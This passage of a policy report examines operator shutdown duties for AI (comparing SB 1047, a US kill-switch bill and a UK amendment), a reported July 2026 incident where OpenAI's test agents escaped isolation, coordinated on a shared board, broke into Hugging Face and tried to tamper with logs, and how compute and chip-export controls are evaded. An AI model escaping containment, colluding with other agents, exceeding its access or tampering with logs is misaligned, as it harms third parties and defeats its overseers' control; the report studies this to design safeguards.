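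The table compares SB 1047's operator section with the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) in the UK Parliament.

| | SB 1047, operator section | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be ready | Operators of very large clusters | Firms that offer a model costing over $100 million in compute and earn at least $500 million a year from it | Data center operators |
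| Trigger | None stated | An incident such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or a loss of control | Reasonable belief that an AI system helped compromise a network and poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who gives the order | Not stated | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of state |
| Milder options | None stated | Slow the model, disable an ability, suspend it, switch to a backup | Stop an AI system instead of the whole data center |
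| Before restarting | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Incident report and measures to prevent a repeat |
| When the order expires | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Under the American bill, the secretary can give an emergency order only after determining that an incident has occurred. The bill lets regulators require firms to prepare milder steps for when there is evidence of a credible risk, but it does not expressly let the secretary order those steps before an incident. The British amendment allows action earlier, when there is a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, but only if an AI system has already contributed to a security or operational failure.

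Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September, arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which quotes the BBC. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

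This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs mainly abroad. It is much weaker when the machines causing the harm are in Britain, because the British operator can then stop them. The amendment was written for both situations, but the government's answer addresses only the first.

The bill already lets ministers give regulated companies some directions for national security. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026) records an attempt in February to let ministers also make those companies "remove, disable or modify" hardware or software. In October the government proposed its own amendment, which would help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Commons considered changes from the Lords on November 24. Four days later, Business Quarter's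 *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the legislation as still progressing through Parliament.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for material that would help them do well in the tests.

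Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the incident for METR, an independent evaluator (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had shared a message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report gives the times in UTC.

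| Date | Event | Who could have acted |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that someone has taken over an internal service and shuts the service down; tests resume on July 7 | OpenAI |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the public internet through the rebuilt service | OpenAI, perhaps its cloud provider |
| July 9, 08:30 | Agents run code in an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, has hosted there | Modal or its customer |
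| July 11, 04:38 | Hugging Face's servers reveal internal information | Hugging Face |
| July 11, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on those servers | Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the break-in to its agents and stops the tests | OpenAI |

OpenAI ran at least part of its research environment on a public cloud, so an outside provider might have been able to cut the agents off. But it had little reason to, because the agents were running models rather than training a new one, and their power use would not necessarily have looked unusual. On July 8 the provider might have seen connections to public websites, but it had no way of knowing that OpenAI meant to prevent them.

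If OpenAI had told its provider in advance which outside addresses the tests could contact, the provider could have blocked all others, or at least raised an alarm about them, without reading OpenAI's code or understanding the agents' goals. The first alarm would have come on July 8, more than three days before Hugging Face's servers revealed anything. It might have come weeks earlier, because other agents had reached the internet in May.

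Modal had the next opportunity to intervene, about 44 hours before that first leak. The agents were using an application that one of its customers had left open to the public. Modal has confirmed that its own platform stayed secure. The application belonged to a hacking benchmark, so strange code was probably less alarming there than on a shop's website. Suspending the application would have removed a base that the agents later used against Hugging Face, but the agents would have kept running on OpenAI's machines.

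According to OpenAI's first account, Hugging Face detected the activity and stopped it on its own servers. But Hugging Face couldn't switch off the source, and even OpenAI did not yet know its agents were responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer worried about its data. Three days later, the companies found that Hugging Face had already replaced some of the stolen credentials in OpenAI's files. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. A provider with a staffed emergency line might have helped the companies make the connection sooner.

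Identifying the attacker was also the key need in an exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential*. The players acted as senior American security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In such an attack, officials can't order the right operator to act until they know whose machines are involved.

OpenAI had the best opportunity to act two weeks before the break-in, when it had both the evidence and the power to do so. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the June 27 alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but saw no need to stop. A shutdown duty on an outside operator would have helped at that point only if OpenAI had also been required to tell the operator what it had found.

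OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when its monitors send an urgent alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A cloud provider can't normally read that reasoning, so its monitoring would be a poor substitute for the developer's. The provider could still usefully keep separate records, because the agents tried to tamper with logs.

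The incident also provides some evidence of how long a shutdown takes. OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 but did not report until July 23 that all work with that family of internal models had been shut down. It then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. Finding every copy took nine days, even though the search was within a single company that wanted to find them.

Neither of the 2026 proposals would clearly have applied to the break-in. The American bill excludes events during "structured testing" and covers models that a company offers to others, but the model mainly responsible was for internal research only. The bill's text dates from July 13, before the public knew of the break-in. The British amendment also concerns systems available to the public or to essential services. A law that applies only after a model's release would miss accidents during testing,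 when a developer may have deliberately turned safeguards off.

### Where a shutdown fails

Shutting down a model does not stop anyone from running a stolen copy of its weights. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of ten gigabits a second, so an operator that learns of the theft an hour later is too late to prevent it. The AI Diffusion Rule's limit on outgoing data would have stretched the same transfer over six months, giving the operator time to act.

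If a dangerous system has spread to computers around the world, governments have only much cruder options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers three that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly. It could detonate a nuclear weapon at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialized AI tools to fight the system. A pulse or an internet shutdown would also disable much of what people were trying to protect, and the AI tools would themselves have to stay under control. Vermeer told Vox that people propose such wild options as if they were viable. An operator's ability to shut a system down is most valuable earlier, while the system still depends on machines that someone can identify.

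**Several providers host the same service.** Large developers run their models in many data centers, and OpenAI has rented from at least five companies. If one provider shuts down its copies, the developer's software may send users to the others. An order therefore has to reach every provider at about the same time, or go to the developer, which knows where all the copies are supposed to be. If a developer runs its own chips and refuses the order, there is no outside provider to carry it out.

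A shutdown order may cover a model that hospitals or banks depend on. The American bill directs officials to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it mentions moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving users works only if the order doesn't cover the site where the replacement runs. An order to close a whole data center might take the replacement and a hospital's unrelated records offline along with the dangerous model. A careless shutdown could cause large-scale disruption of essential services, which the British amendment counts as a catastrophe.

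A false alarm is easiest to tolerate when the pause is short and few people depend on the work. Suppose pausing a training run for one day costs $4.3 million in rent and would prevent $100 million in damage if the danger were real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of real danger is above about 4 percent. For a model that hospitals use, the calculation would also have to include the harm to patients from a pause, so officials would need much stronger evidence. This is a reason to let operators pause training or tests on fairly weak evidence and to require more before they stop a public service.

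### What a workable duty would specify

An operator should be able to recognize the trigger for a shutdown without judging a model's safety. For an ordinary shutdown, the trigger could be a written order from a regulator. For an emergency, it could be traffic to an address the developer had ruled out, or a warning from a victim whose records point to the operator's machines. The operator would then call the developer and pause the work if nobody could explain the signal within 30 minutes, as in OpenAI's new rule.

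An operator should be able to act alone for only a short time, perhaps 24 hours, and only to pause training, testing or systems that are attacking someone. A named official should have to approve stopping a public service or continuing any pause past the first day, and the customer should be able to challenge that decision. The official would need staff on duty at weekends, since the agents ran their first command on Hugging Face's servers on a Saturday.

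Deciding what to shut down is harder, because an operator can't stop one model without knowing where it runs. The developer could keep a current list of the clusters that run each large model and the essential services that depend on them. The operator would then start with the smallest effective step, such as closing one cluster's outside connections. The operator would need the list before an emergency, and the list would need protection because it is sensitive.

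None of the three texts compared above sets an expiry date for a shutdown. An order could lapse after, for example, seven days unless the official renewed it and gave reasons. While the order was in force, the operator would have to preserve the weights, saved training copies and logs, and keep the chips reserved for the customer. Someone would have to pay for the idle chips, and if the alarm proved false, it would be reasonable to charge the government that prolonged the pause.

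Restarting after a shutdown needs separate rules because a hurried restart can repeat the accident. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, two days after discovering the takeover of its internal service, and agents were back on the internet within a day or so. The British amendment would require an incident report and preventive measures before a data center could resume. Essential services should be able to return sooner on an older model that was not involved in the incident.

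An operator that acts on an order or a listed trigger in good faith should not have to compensate the customer for lost profits. Without that protection, its lawyers would probably advise it to wait. It should still be liable if it deletes a customer's work or uses a false emergency to get rid of a competitor. The law could punish an operator for ignoring an order or a listed trigger, but not for missing a danger it had no means of seeing. The American bill would fine a company up to $20 million for each day it defied an order. That is more than four times the daily rent on 60,000 H100s, so an operator facing the same fine would lose money by protecting a customer of that size.

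Operators would also have to practice. The British amendment calls for regular emergency exercises and secure channels for receiving orders. A useful exercise would measure the time from the first call until the last copy stopped. Someone else would then search for copies the operator had missed.

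## How upstream controls are evaded, in fuel and in computing

An operator can report or shut down only the computing it knows about and is willing to admit to. Fuel tax officials had the same problem at terminals. When the U.S. Department of the Treasury recommended collecting gasoline tax there, it assumed some evasion would continue under any system. Evaders adapted by looking for fuel that left the terminal untaxed or never passed through one. Researchers for the National Academies interviewed 35 tax officials and industry representatives in 2004 and 2005 and concluded that states taxing at the terminal were more likely to see smuggling, unreported imports, blending and false refund claims.

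Each of the main fuel schemes has a rough counterpart in computing.

| Fuel | Computing | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Untaxed heating oil sold as diesel | Restricted training declared as exempt work | A physical mark or measurement |
| Unreported imports and bootlegging | Smuggled chips and hidden sites abroad | Chip location checks |
| Chains of shell firms | Resellers and front companies | Ownership registers |
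| Terminals under criminal control | Operators and sellers that look away | Audits, whistleblower rewards, liability |
| Purchases kept below a registration limit | Training split between providers | Pooled records |

### Heating oil in trucks, exempt work in data centers

Until the government began requiring red dye in untaxed fuel in October 1993, a dealer could buy heating oil tax-free and sell it to truckers as diesel, and inspectors had no quick way to tell the two apart.

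Economists also used the dye's introduction to measure the earlier fraud. In *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, Marion and Muehlegger (2008) compared fuel sales before and after it. Diesel sales rose by 26 percent, while heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. If the whole increase came from fuel that had been escaping the tax, then 26 of every 126 gallons of highway diesel, or about 21 percent, had been untaxed.

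Other patterns in the sales support this explanation. The effect was larger in states with higher taxes and in states where audits were likely to cost more. Heating oil sales also responded less to temperature before the dye was introduced than afterward, which suggests that much of the oil had been going into trucks. Marion and Muehlegger estimated that a 10 percent increase in the tax rate raised revenue by 6 percent before the dye, and would have raised it by 8.5 percent without evasion.

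Tax receipts show a similar but smaller effect. GAO's *Diesel Fuel Excise Tax Change* (1996) reports that diesel tax collections rose by about $1.2 billion, or 22.5 percent, in 1994, not counting an increase in the tax rate. Highway use rose by only about 2.2 percent. After allowing for refunds and economic growth, the Treasury attributed $600 million to $700 million of the increase to better compliance, or 11 to 13 percent of the previous year's revenue. That gain can't all be attributed to the dye, because Congress also moved federal collection to the terminal and inspectors increased their checks on the road.

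Evaders then turned to undyed products. In an earlier version of their study, Marion and Muehlegger found that sales of kerosene and jet fuel rose after dyeing began. A retailer who mixed one gallon of untaxed kerosene into two gallons of taxed diesel could sell three gallons after paying tax on two. The government couldn't easily dye all kerosene, because some home heaters need undyed kerosene to run safely. According to industry sources cited by GAO, more than 90 percent of American kerosene went to home heating or aircraft, which were lawful untaxed uses.

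Other evaders interfered with the dye or abused refunds. The National Academies report describes an Indiana dealer whom police arrested for tampering with the equipment that adds the dye. In Ontario, an inspector saw a fuel hauler buy tax-free fuel with cash and pour green dye into it to hide the red. Tests could still identify it as untaxed diesel because the province also used an invisible marker. In Brooklyn, a dealer claimed tax refunds on fuel supposedly sold to a railroad, but the fuel had gone to filling stations. He evaded $684,318 in tax on more than 2.8 million gallons and received a five-year prison sentence.

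The closest counterpart in computing is the exemption for recommender systems in the November 2026 export rule. A Chinese customer could rent chips for a shopping recommender and train a language model on them. The classifiers described earlier would help little, since they mostly distinguish training from other work and both jobs are training. A provider could instead put exempt customers on clusters whose networks are too slow for frontier training, which would work somewhat like the dye. But large recommender systems may need fast networks too, just as heaters need clear kerosene. Nobody appears to have tried limiting network speed as a regulatory condition.

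The fuel study also suggests how BIS, the export-control agency, could learn whether customers abuse the exemption. It would need to total exempt and licensed computing before tightening its checks. If the exempt total then fell sharply while the licensed total rose, the shift would roughly measure past abuse. BIS could also compare a customer's exempt computing with the number of people who use its shop or app. The two should usually rise and fall together, as heating oil use does with cold weather.

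### Smuggled fuel and smuggled chips

Bootleggers buy fuel in a low-tax state and sell it in a high-tax one without paying the difference. Others claim fuel is for export and then sell it at home. The National Academies cites two brothers who bought untaxed fuel from Texas refineries "for export" and delivered it to 25 convenience stores they owned in the state. A court convicted them in 2001 of evading more than $12 million in taxes through this and other schemes.

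Illegal imports from foreign refineries are much harder to document. Officials suspected them, but the researchers found no criminal prosecutions. A Washington State study counted an average of 1.6 fuel tankers an hour crossing from Canada at two border posts. When inspectors began openly weighing trucks and checking tanks, the traffic dropped markedly within three days. Drivers had apparently warned one another, although a normal decline in deliveries could explain part of the drop.

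Chips are worth far more than fuel for their size. Trade records from the Megaspeed case, described below, imply a price of about $45,000 for one advanced Nvidia chip. The federal tax on a tanker truck of gasoline was $728 in 1987. A chip smuggler earns only the markup, but a 10 percent markup on one such chip is still $4,500. Drivers also burn smuggled fuel within weeks, while a smuggled chip keeps working for years, so each chip shipment does more harm but investigators have longer to find it.

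In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling after they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The government said it had seized more than $50 million in chips and cash in the wider operation. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips, less than a tenth of the number needed for a 90-day run of 10^26 operations.

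Estimates of the total are much larger and much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If those were all H100s, they could support two simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Cotton (2025), a Republican senator, cited a press estimate that sellers had moved $1 billion worth of controlled chips to China in three months of 2025. At $45,000 each, that would be about 22,000 chips a quarter, a rate well within the think tank's annual range.

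Neither estimate comes from a count. Cotton also cited reports of a growing repair business in China for banned Nvidia chips. This is useful indirect evidence that the chips are there, but it doesn't show whether they were smuggled or imported before the controls.

Ten thousand smuggled H100s running abroad, at a little over one kilowatt each, would draw about 11 megawatts, which the local electricity company would notice. An American regulator would learn of it only if the company or its government passed the information on. The IRS had a comparable difficulty inside the United States. It filed liens worth $79.3 million against three distributors on the St. Regis Mohawk reservation for importing more than 400 million gallons of fuel from Canada, but the National Academies found that the IRS had not enforced them.

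### Front companies and Megaspeed

People kept using daisy chains to evade state fuel taxes for a time after the federal government moved the collection point for its own fuel tax. Two men pleaded guilty in 1997 to defrauding California of $8.5 million through a chain that ran from 1992 to 1995. In the chip trade, shell companies mainly hide the real buyer.

In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending chips to China through a Tampa company whose name suggested a real estate business. According to the indictment, the company never dealt in real estate. Prosecutors said that 400 Nvidia A100 chips had reached China and that officials had stopped later shipments of faster chips.

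A much larger investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that American officials suspect of helping to move advanced Nvidia chips to China.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department begins investigating Megaspeed | Government statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | Government statement |
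| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on a "no sell" list; federal agents visit the company and interview Alice Huang | Government statement |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed imports at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips into Malaysia, worth about $787 million | Bloomberg, from Malaysian trade records |
| November 2026 | The United States blacklists Megaspeed and six affiliates | Commerce Department action |
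| December 1, 2026 | Jensen Huang accepts under oath that some Nvidia chips reached China | A congressman's account of a closed interview |

The government's dates come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, which The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) summarizes. The departments promised to pursue Megaspeed for "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The statement confirms a criminal investigation but doesn't establish that Megaspeed committed a crime.

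*Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes its import figure from Bloomberg. The figure is good evidence that Nvidia's block failed to keep its chips from Megaspeed. Nvidia sells many chips through companies that build servers, so stopping its own sales may not stop theirs. The figure does not show that the chips went on to China. If a GB300 is at least as fast as the Nvidia B200 discussed earlier, the chips in that one import could perform 10^26 operations in about 73 days at 40 percent utilization.

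The legality of the purchases may depend on whether a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips. Sellers need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the chips stay in Malaysia. Cotton's letter, which relies on a newspaper investigation, calls Megaspeed a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese cloud company with state ownership. It also describes near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore, and a Malaysian data center where American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes.

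Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place. But according to Bloomberg, the count Nvidia gave American officials of chips that partners had sold to Megaspeed was 50,000 too low. Nvidia also said it had visited eight data center operators, and two of them told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed hardware. These may have been honest mistakes in a complicated supply chain, but Nvidia, as the seller, had the most to gain from a reassuring result, and outsiders found the discrepancies.

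Jensen Huang's position has also shifted. In a prepared statement, he said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, Huang agreed after 11 hours of questions that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The admission, as Meeks describes it, concerns Nvidia chips in general, so it doesn't establish whether Megaspeed diverted any. The committee's Republicans said that Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had checked the company.

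Nvidia says the government never sent it an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a seller needs a license for a particular customer. It also says it asked officials whether it had to stop supplying Megaspeed and that they said no. If both are true, the government suspected Megaspeed for well over a year without formally warning its main supplier, and private firms screen customers badly when officials don't share their suspicions.

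About two years after the investigation began, the United States put Megaspeed on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of organizations that need a license to receive American technology. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) suggests that the company may still be able to get weaker chips.

Nothing in the public record suggests that Megaspeed's customers trained a dangerous model. The case matters for AI safety because a safety regulator would depend on the same sellers, landlords and inventories to find a developer that was hiding.

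### When the collector takes part

Collecting a tax from a few firms works badly if some of those firms are dishonest. When the Treasury recommended moving the gasoline tax upstream, it also warned that daisy chains were appearing at larger terminals. In some areas, federal agents had information that organized crime leaders had "significant influence in, or direct control of," those terminals. Controlling a terminal gives a criminal more reach than controlling a wholesaler, because he can falsify the records of everyone who loads there rather than just steal the tax on one wholesaler's sales.

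Large, solvent firms can also take part in evasion, as tobacco companies did in Canada. In the early 1990s, Canadian manufacturers exported cigarettes to the United States free of Canadian tax, and smugglers brought many of them back. In 2008, Imperial Tobacco Canada and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges pleaded guilty to an offense under Canada's excise law and agreed to pay up to C$1.15 billion in fines and civil settlements. The companies were easy to find and could afford to pay, but the penalty came more than a decade after the smuggling.

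The closest documented case in AI hardware has so far only been alleged. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, which builds servers with Nvidia chips, and two other people with diverting servers to China. According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in 2025. Prosecutors also said that the defendants used dummy servers to mislead inspectors, which, if true, means that counting servers would not have revealed the diversion.

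An operator can help a customer evade the rules by asking few questions. Renting out 60,000 H100s brings in about $4.3 million a day at the price assumed earlier, so a provider loses a lot of money if the customer fails a check. But the provider also has staff who know what the customer is doing, so whistleblowing is more promising here than in a chain of shell companies with no employees.

### Splitting a run to stay below the threshold

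A customer can also avoid a report without breaking any provider's rules. Suppose a developer splits a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations evenly among three providers. Each provider runs about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below a reporting threshold of 10^26, so none has to report.

| Providers | Operations at each | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? | Rent at each, at $3 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
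| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | $780 million |
| 3 | 6.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | $260 million |
| 21 | 9.5 × 10^24 | No | No | $37 million |

Each of the three providers would notice a $260 million customer, but wouldn't know that the other two had similar contracts. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would expose all three parts, and the developer would then need 21 providers to stay hidden.

Splitting one training run between distant sites makes it less efficient, but a developer can avoid most of that loss by doing each stage at a different provider, with basic training at one and reinforcement learning at another. Large developers already rent from several providers for commercial reasons, so splitting the work is poor evidence of bad intent.

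A developer might avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run among suppliers. Fuel officials face a milder version of this problem. To save paperwork, a state can let people buy a limited amount of dyed diesel without registering, but a buyer might then divide purchases between dealers to stay under the limit. Banking law prohibits this kind of splitting directly. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to break up a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is lawful. A compute law could also prohibit splitting a run to avoid a threshold. Prosecutors would have to prove that the developer split the run for that purpose, which would be difficult if it had an ordinary reason to use three suppliers.

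### How many people enforce the rules

BIS has a small staff for controls that reach data centers around the world. It had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025, and Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. Megaspeed's reported import in one month was worth more than three times that. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist wrote that one BIS export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS can get help from the Justice Department and customs officers, as it did in the cases above, but it must still review licenses, write rules and check how buyers use the chips.

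The November 2026 rule adds to this work by requiring BIS to judge license applications from data centers with Chinese customers. A safety regulator that relied on BIS would have to share inspectors with these other tasks, and few of those inspectors are likely to be experts on AI models.

Fuel taxes show how easily governments underfund enforcement even when it raises more money than it costs. *Revenue Impact of Diesel Fuel Dyeing*, a federal note from the 1990s, reports that Congress had authorized $5 million a year for the Federal Highway Administration's programs against tax evasion. That was less than 1 percent of the Treasury's revenue gain from improved compliance in 1994. The agency's funds still fell by about 12.5 percent in fiscal year 1996. An AI safety agency would find it harder to defend its budget, because preventing accidents brings in no revenue.

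### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Pooled records have the best support from other fields. Each provider would report large customers to a regulator, which would add up the totals. With a reporting floor of 10^25 operations, the three reports in the example would come to 2 × 10^26 and reveal the run. Tax authorities already match reports in this way. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied audits of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Taxpayers rarely understated income that an employer or bank had also reported, but often understated income that only they reported.

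GAO noted in 1992 that Florida was already using a database of fuel sales to combat tax evasion, and that the IRS was considering one. No government has tried pooling cloud providers' records to find training runs split among them. Each customer's total would include computing for chatbots and other lawful work, so the regulator would have to ask some innocent customers for explanations. Pooling the records would also not help if the developer had rented from each provider through a different shell company.

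Ownership registers would address that problem, but there is little evidence that they work. New York made fuel distributors register again after a significant change of ownership and could seize the fuel and equipment of those that didn't. This was a sensible response to criminals who bought honest firms for their registrations. New York's tax revenue rose after its reforms, but the state also changed the point at which it collected the tax, so nobody can isolate the register's effect. A register of companies that rent very large clusters would have few enough entries for officials to investigate each one. Officials would still depend on foreign governments to identify the owners of foreign companies.

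Chip location checks are promising but mostly untested. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is within that range, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

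A location check might have shown quickly whether Megaspeed's chips were still in Malaysia. But it doesn't show who is using them, so it can't detect a Chinese customer who rents them over a network or a developer who skips safety tests. In 2025 Cotton proposed a law requiring location checks, and that December Nvidia said it had built optional software to do them. There is little public evidence on how well these systems resist an owner who wants to defeat them.

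Audits have a mixed record. American states must audit at least 3 percent of the fuel tax returns that interstate trucking firms file, and several officials told the National Academies that these audits cost more than they recovered, though they may still deter some cheating. The border study suggests that visible inspections can divert traffic rather than stop it, and the dummy servers in the New York indictment suggest that counting equipment isn't enough. An auditor of a data center should arrive unannounced, choose which machines to test, and compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's records, and should not work for the company that sold the chips.

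Fairly good evidence supports paying whistleblowers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees revealed 41 percent of the cases in health care, where an informant can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. A Senate bill from 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would offer a share of export fines to people who report violations. Rewards would help less with safety rules if fines were as low as California's, because a share of $1 million may not make up for a lost career.

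Liability for willful blindness targets firms that avoid finding out. In a 2011 case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a person must believe there is a high probability that a fact is true and must deliberately avoid learning it. That is hard to prove against a large company when one employee had the suspicion and another signed the contract. A rule that requires the seller to record its checks is easier to enforce, because a missing record is itself a violation. Enforcement would then depend less on whether executives remember what checks their company made.

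Under a 2004 agreement with the European Union, the tobacco company Philip Morris had to pay when authorities seized large quantities of its genuine cigarettes from smugglers, even without proof of what the company knew. In 2016 the European Commission found that the amount of the company's contraband on the EU market had fallen by about 85 percent between 2006 and 2014. The total illegal trade had not fallen, because smugglers had switched to other brands.

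A similar payment for each chip that investigators find in a prohibited place would give Nvidia and its server partners a reason to track their products closely. Chip smugglers would have fewer substitutes than cigarette smugglers did, because only a few companies make competitive chips. But a payment that applied to only one of those companies would push buyers toward the others.

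## Whether private operators may police AI, and under what safeguards

Pooled records, surprise audits and paid informants would make operators harder to fool, but they would also give a few private companies more power over everyone who needs a lot of computing. Civil-liberties groups, cloud firms and foreign governments object to this for different reasons, and most of their objections would apply even if every technical check worked. Banks and cloud companies have cut off customers for legal and political reasons. The cases below are evidence of how firms use such power, but not of how much it improves safety, because none involved an unsafe AI model.

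### A company deciding who may compute

A cloud provider mainly has to follow a contract it wrote itself, while a court has to hear both sides, give reasons and allow an appeal. Governments can also leave these companies to decide very vague questions. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required an American provider to drop a foreign reseller if there was evidence that the reseller had not made good-faith efforts to prevent hacking, and the provider's own staff would have decided what good faith meant.

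Amazon's removal of Parler is the best-known case of a cloud provider cutting off a customer. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon's servers. On January 9, 2021, three days after a crowd stormed the U.S. Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend the account the following night. Amazon cited 98 posts encouraging violence, which it had reported to Parler over several weeks. Parler sued, arguing among other things that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On January 21, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order Amazon to restore service. The contract also allowed immediate suspension, and Parler had not denied that it was in breach. The site came back on another company's servers on February 15, after five weeks offline.

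Amazon may well have been right about the posts, but it investigated the case, judged it and enforced its own decision, and Parler's site was already down when a neutral party first heard its side. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has long argued that companies this deep in the internet's infrastructure should stay out of decisions about speech. The Manila Principles, which it drew up with other groups in 2015, state that the law should not require an intermediary to restrict content without a judge's order.

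Supporters of operator duties can reply that Amazon did this without a new law. Contracts already give providers this power, and a statute could attach conditions to it, such as a stated reason and a right to appeal. This argument is persuasive if the statute narrows what providers may decide. A law that only required providers to prevent harm would leave their discretion as wide as before and add the threat of a fine.

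### Operation Choke Point and informal pressure

American banks faced that kind of threat in 2013, when the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point. To stop fraudulent merchants from taking money out of people's accounts, prosecutors went after the banks that processed the payments. They sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank, in North Carolina, settled for $1.2 million after prosecutors accused it of ignoring warning signs, including an unusually high share of withdrawals that customers' banks returned.

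The return rate was a fairly good test because a bank could measure it. A second test, a list of "high-risk" merchants, caused the trouble. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published the list of about 30 examples in 2011. It included lawful sellers of firearms and tobacco alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders and gun dealers complained that banks were closing their accounts because of what they sold.

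The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. Its inspector general reported a year later that the list had led some bank executives to think the agency discouraged such customers, especially payday lenders. The Justice Department's ethics office found no evidence that its lawyers had improperly targeted lawful lenders. The department told Congress in August 2017 that the operation was over. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit from payday lenders with a statement that regulatory threats against lawful businesses had no place at the agency.

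People still dispute how many lawful firms lost accounts because of Choke Point, partly because banks rarely explain why they close an account. This uncertainty is itself a problem with informal pressure. A customer can challenge an official's order to close an account, but has nobody to sue if the official only expresses disapproval of a type of customer and the bank makes the decision.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The gun-rights group had alleged that a New York financial regulator pressed insurers and banks to stop dealing with it because of its views. An appeals court later found the regulator immune from damages, so the ruling may be little help to a customer that has already lost its service. The ruling also protects speech, and a developer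 that lost access to a training cluster might have trouble showing that officials were punishing its opinions.

### Refusing too many customers

An operator doesn't need an official's hint to be overcautious if the penalties all point one way. Suppose the law fines an operator *F* for serving a violator and nothing for refusing an innocent customer. The operator earns a profit *m* from the contract and thinks there is a probability *p* that the customer is a violator. It does better to refuse whenever

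*p* × *F* > *m*

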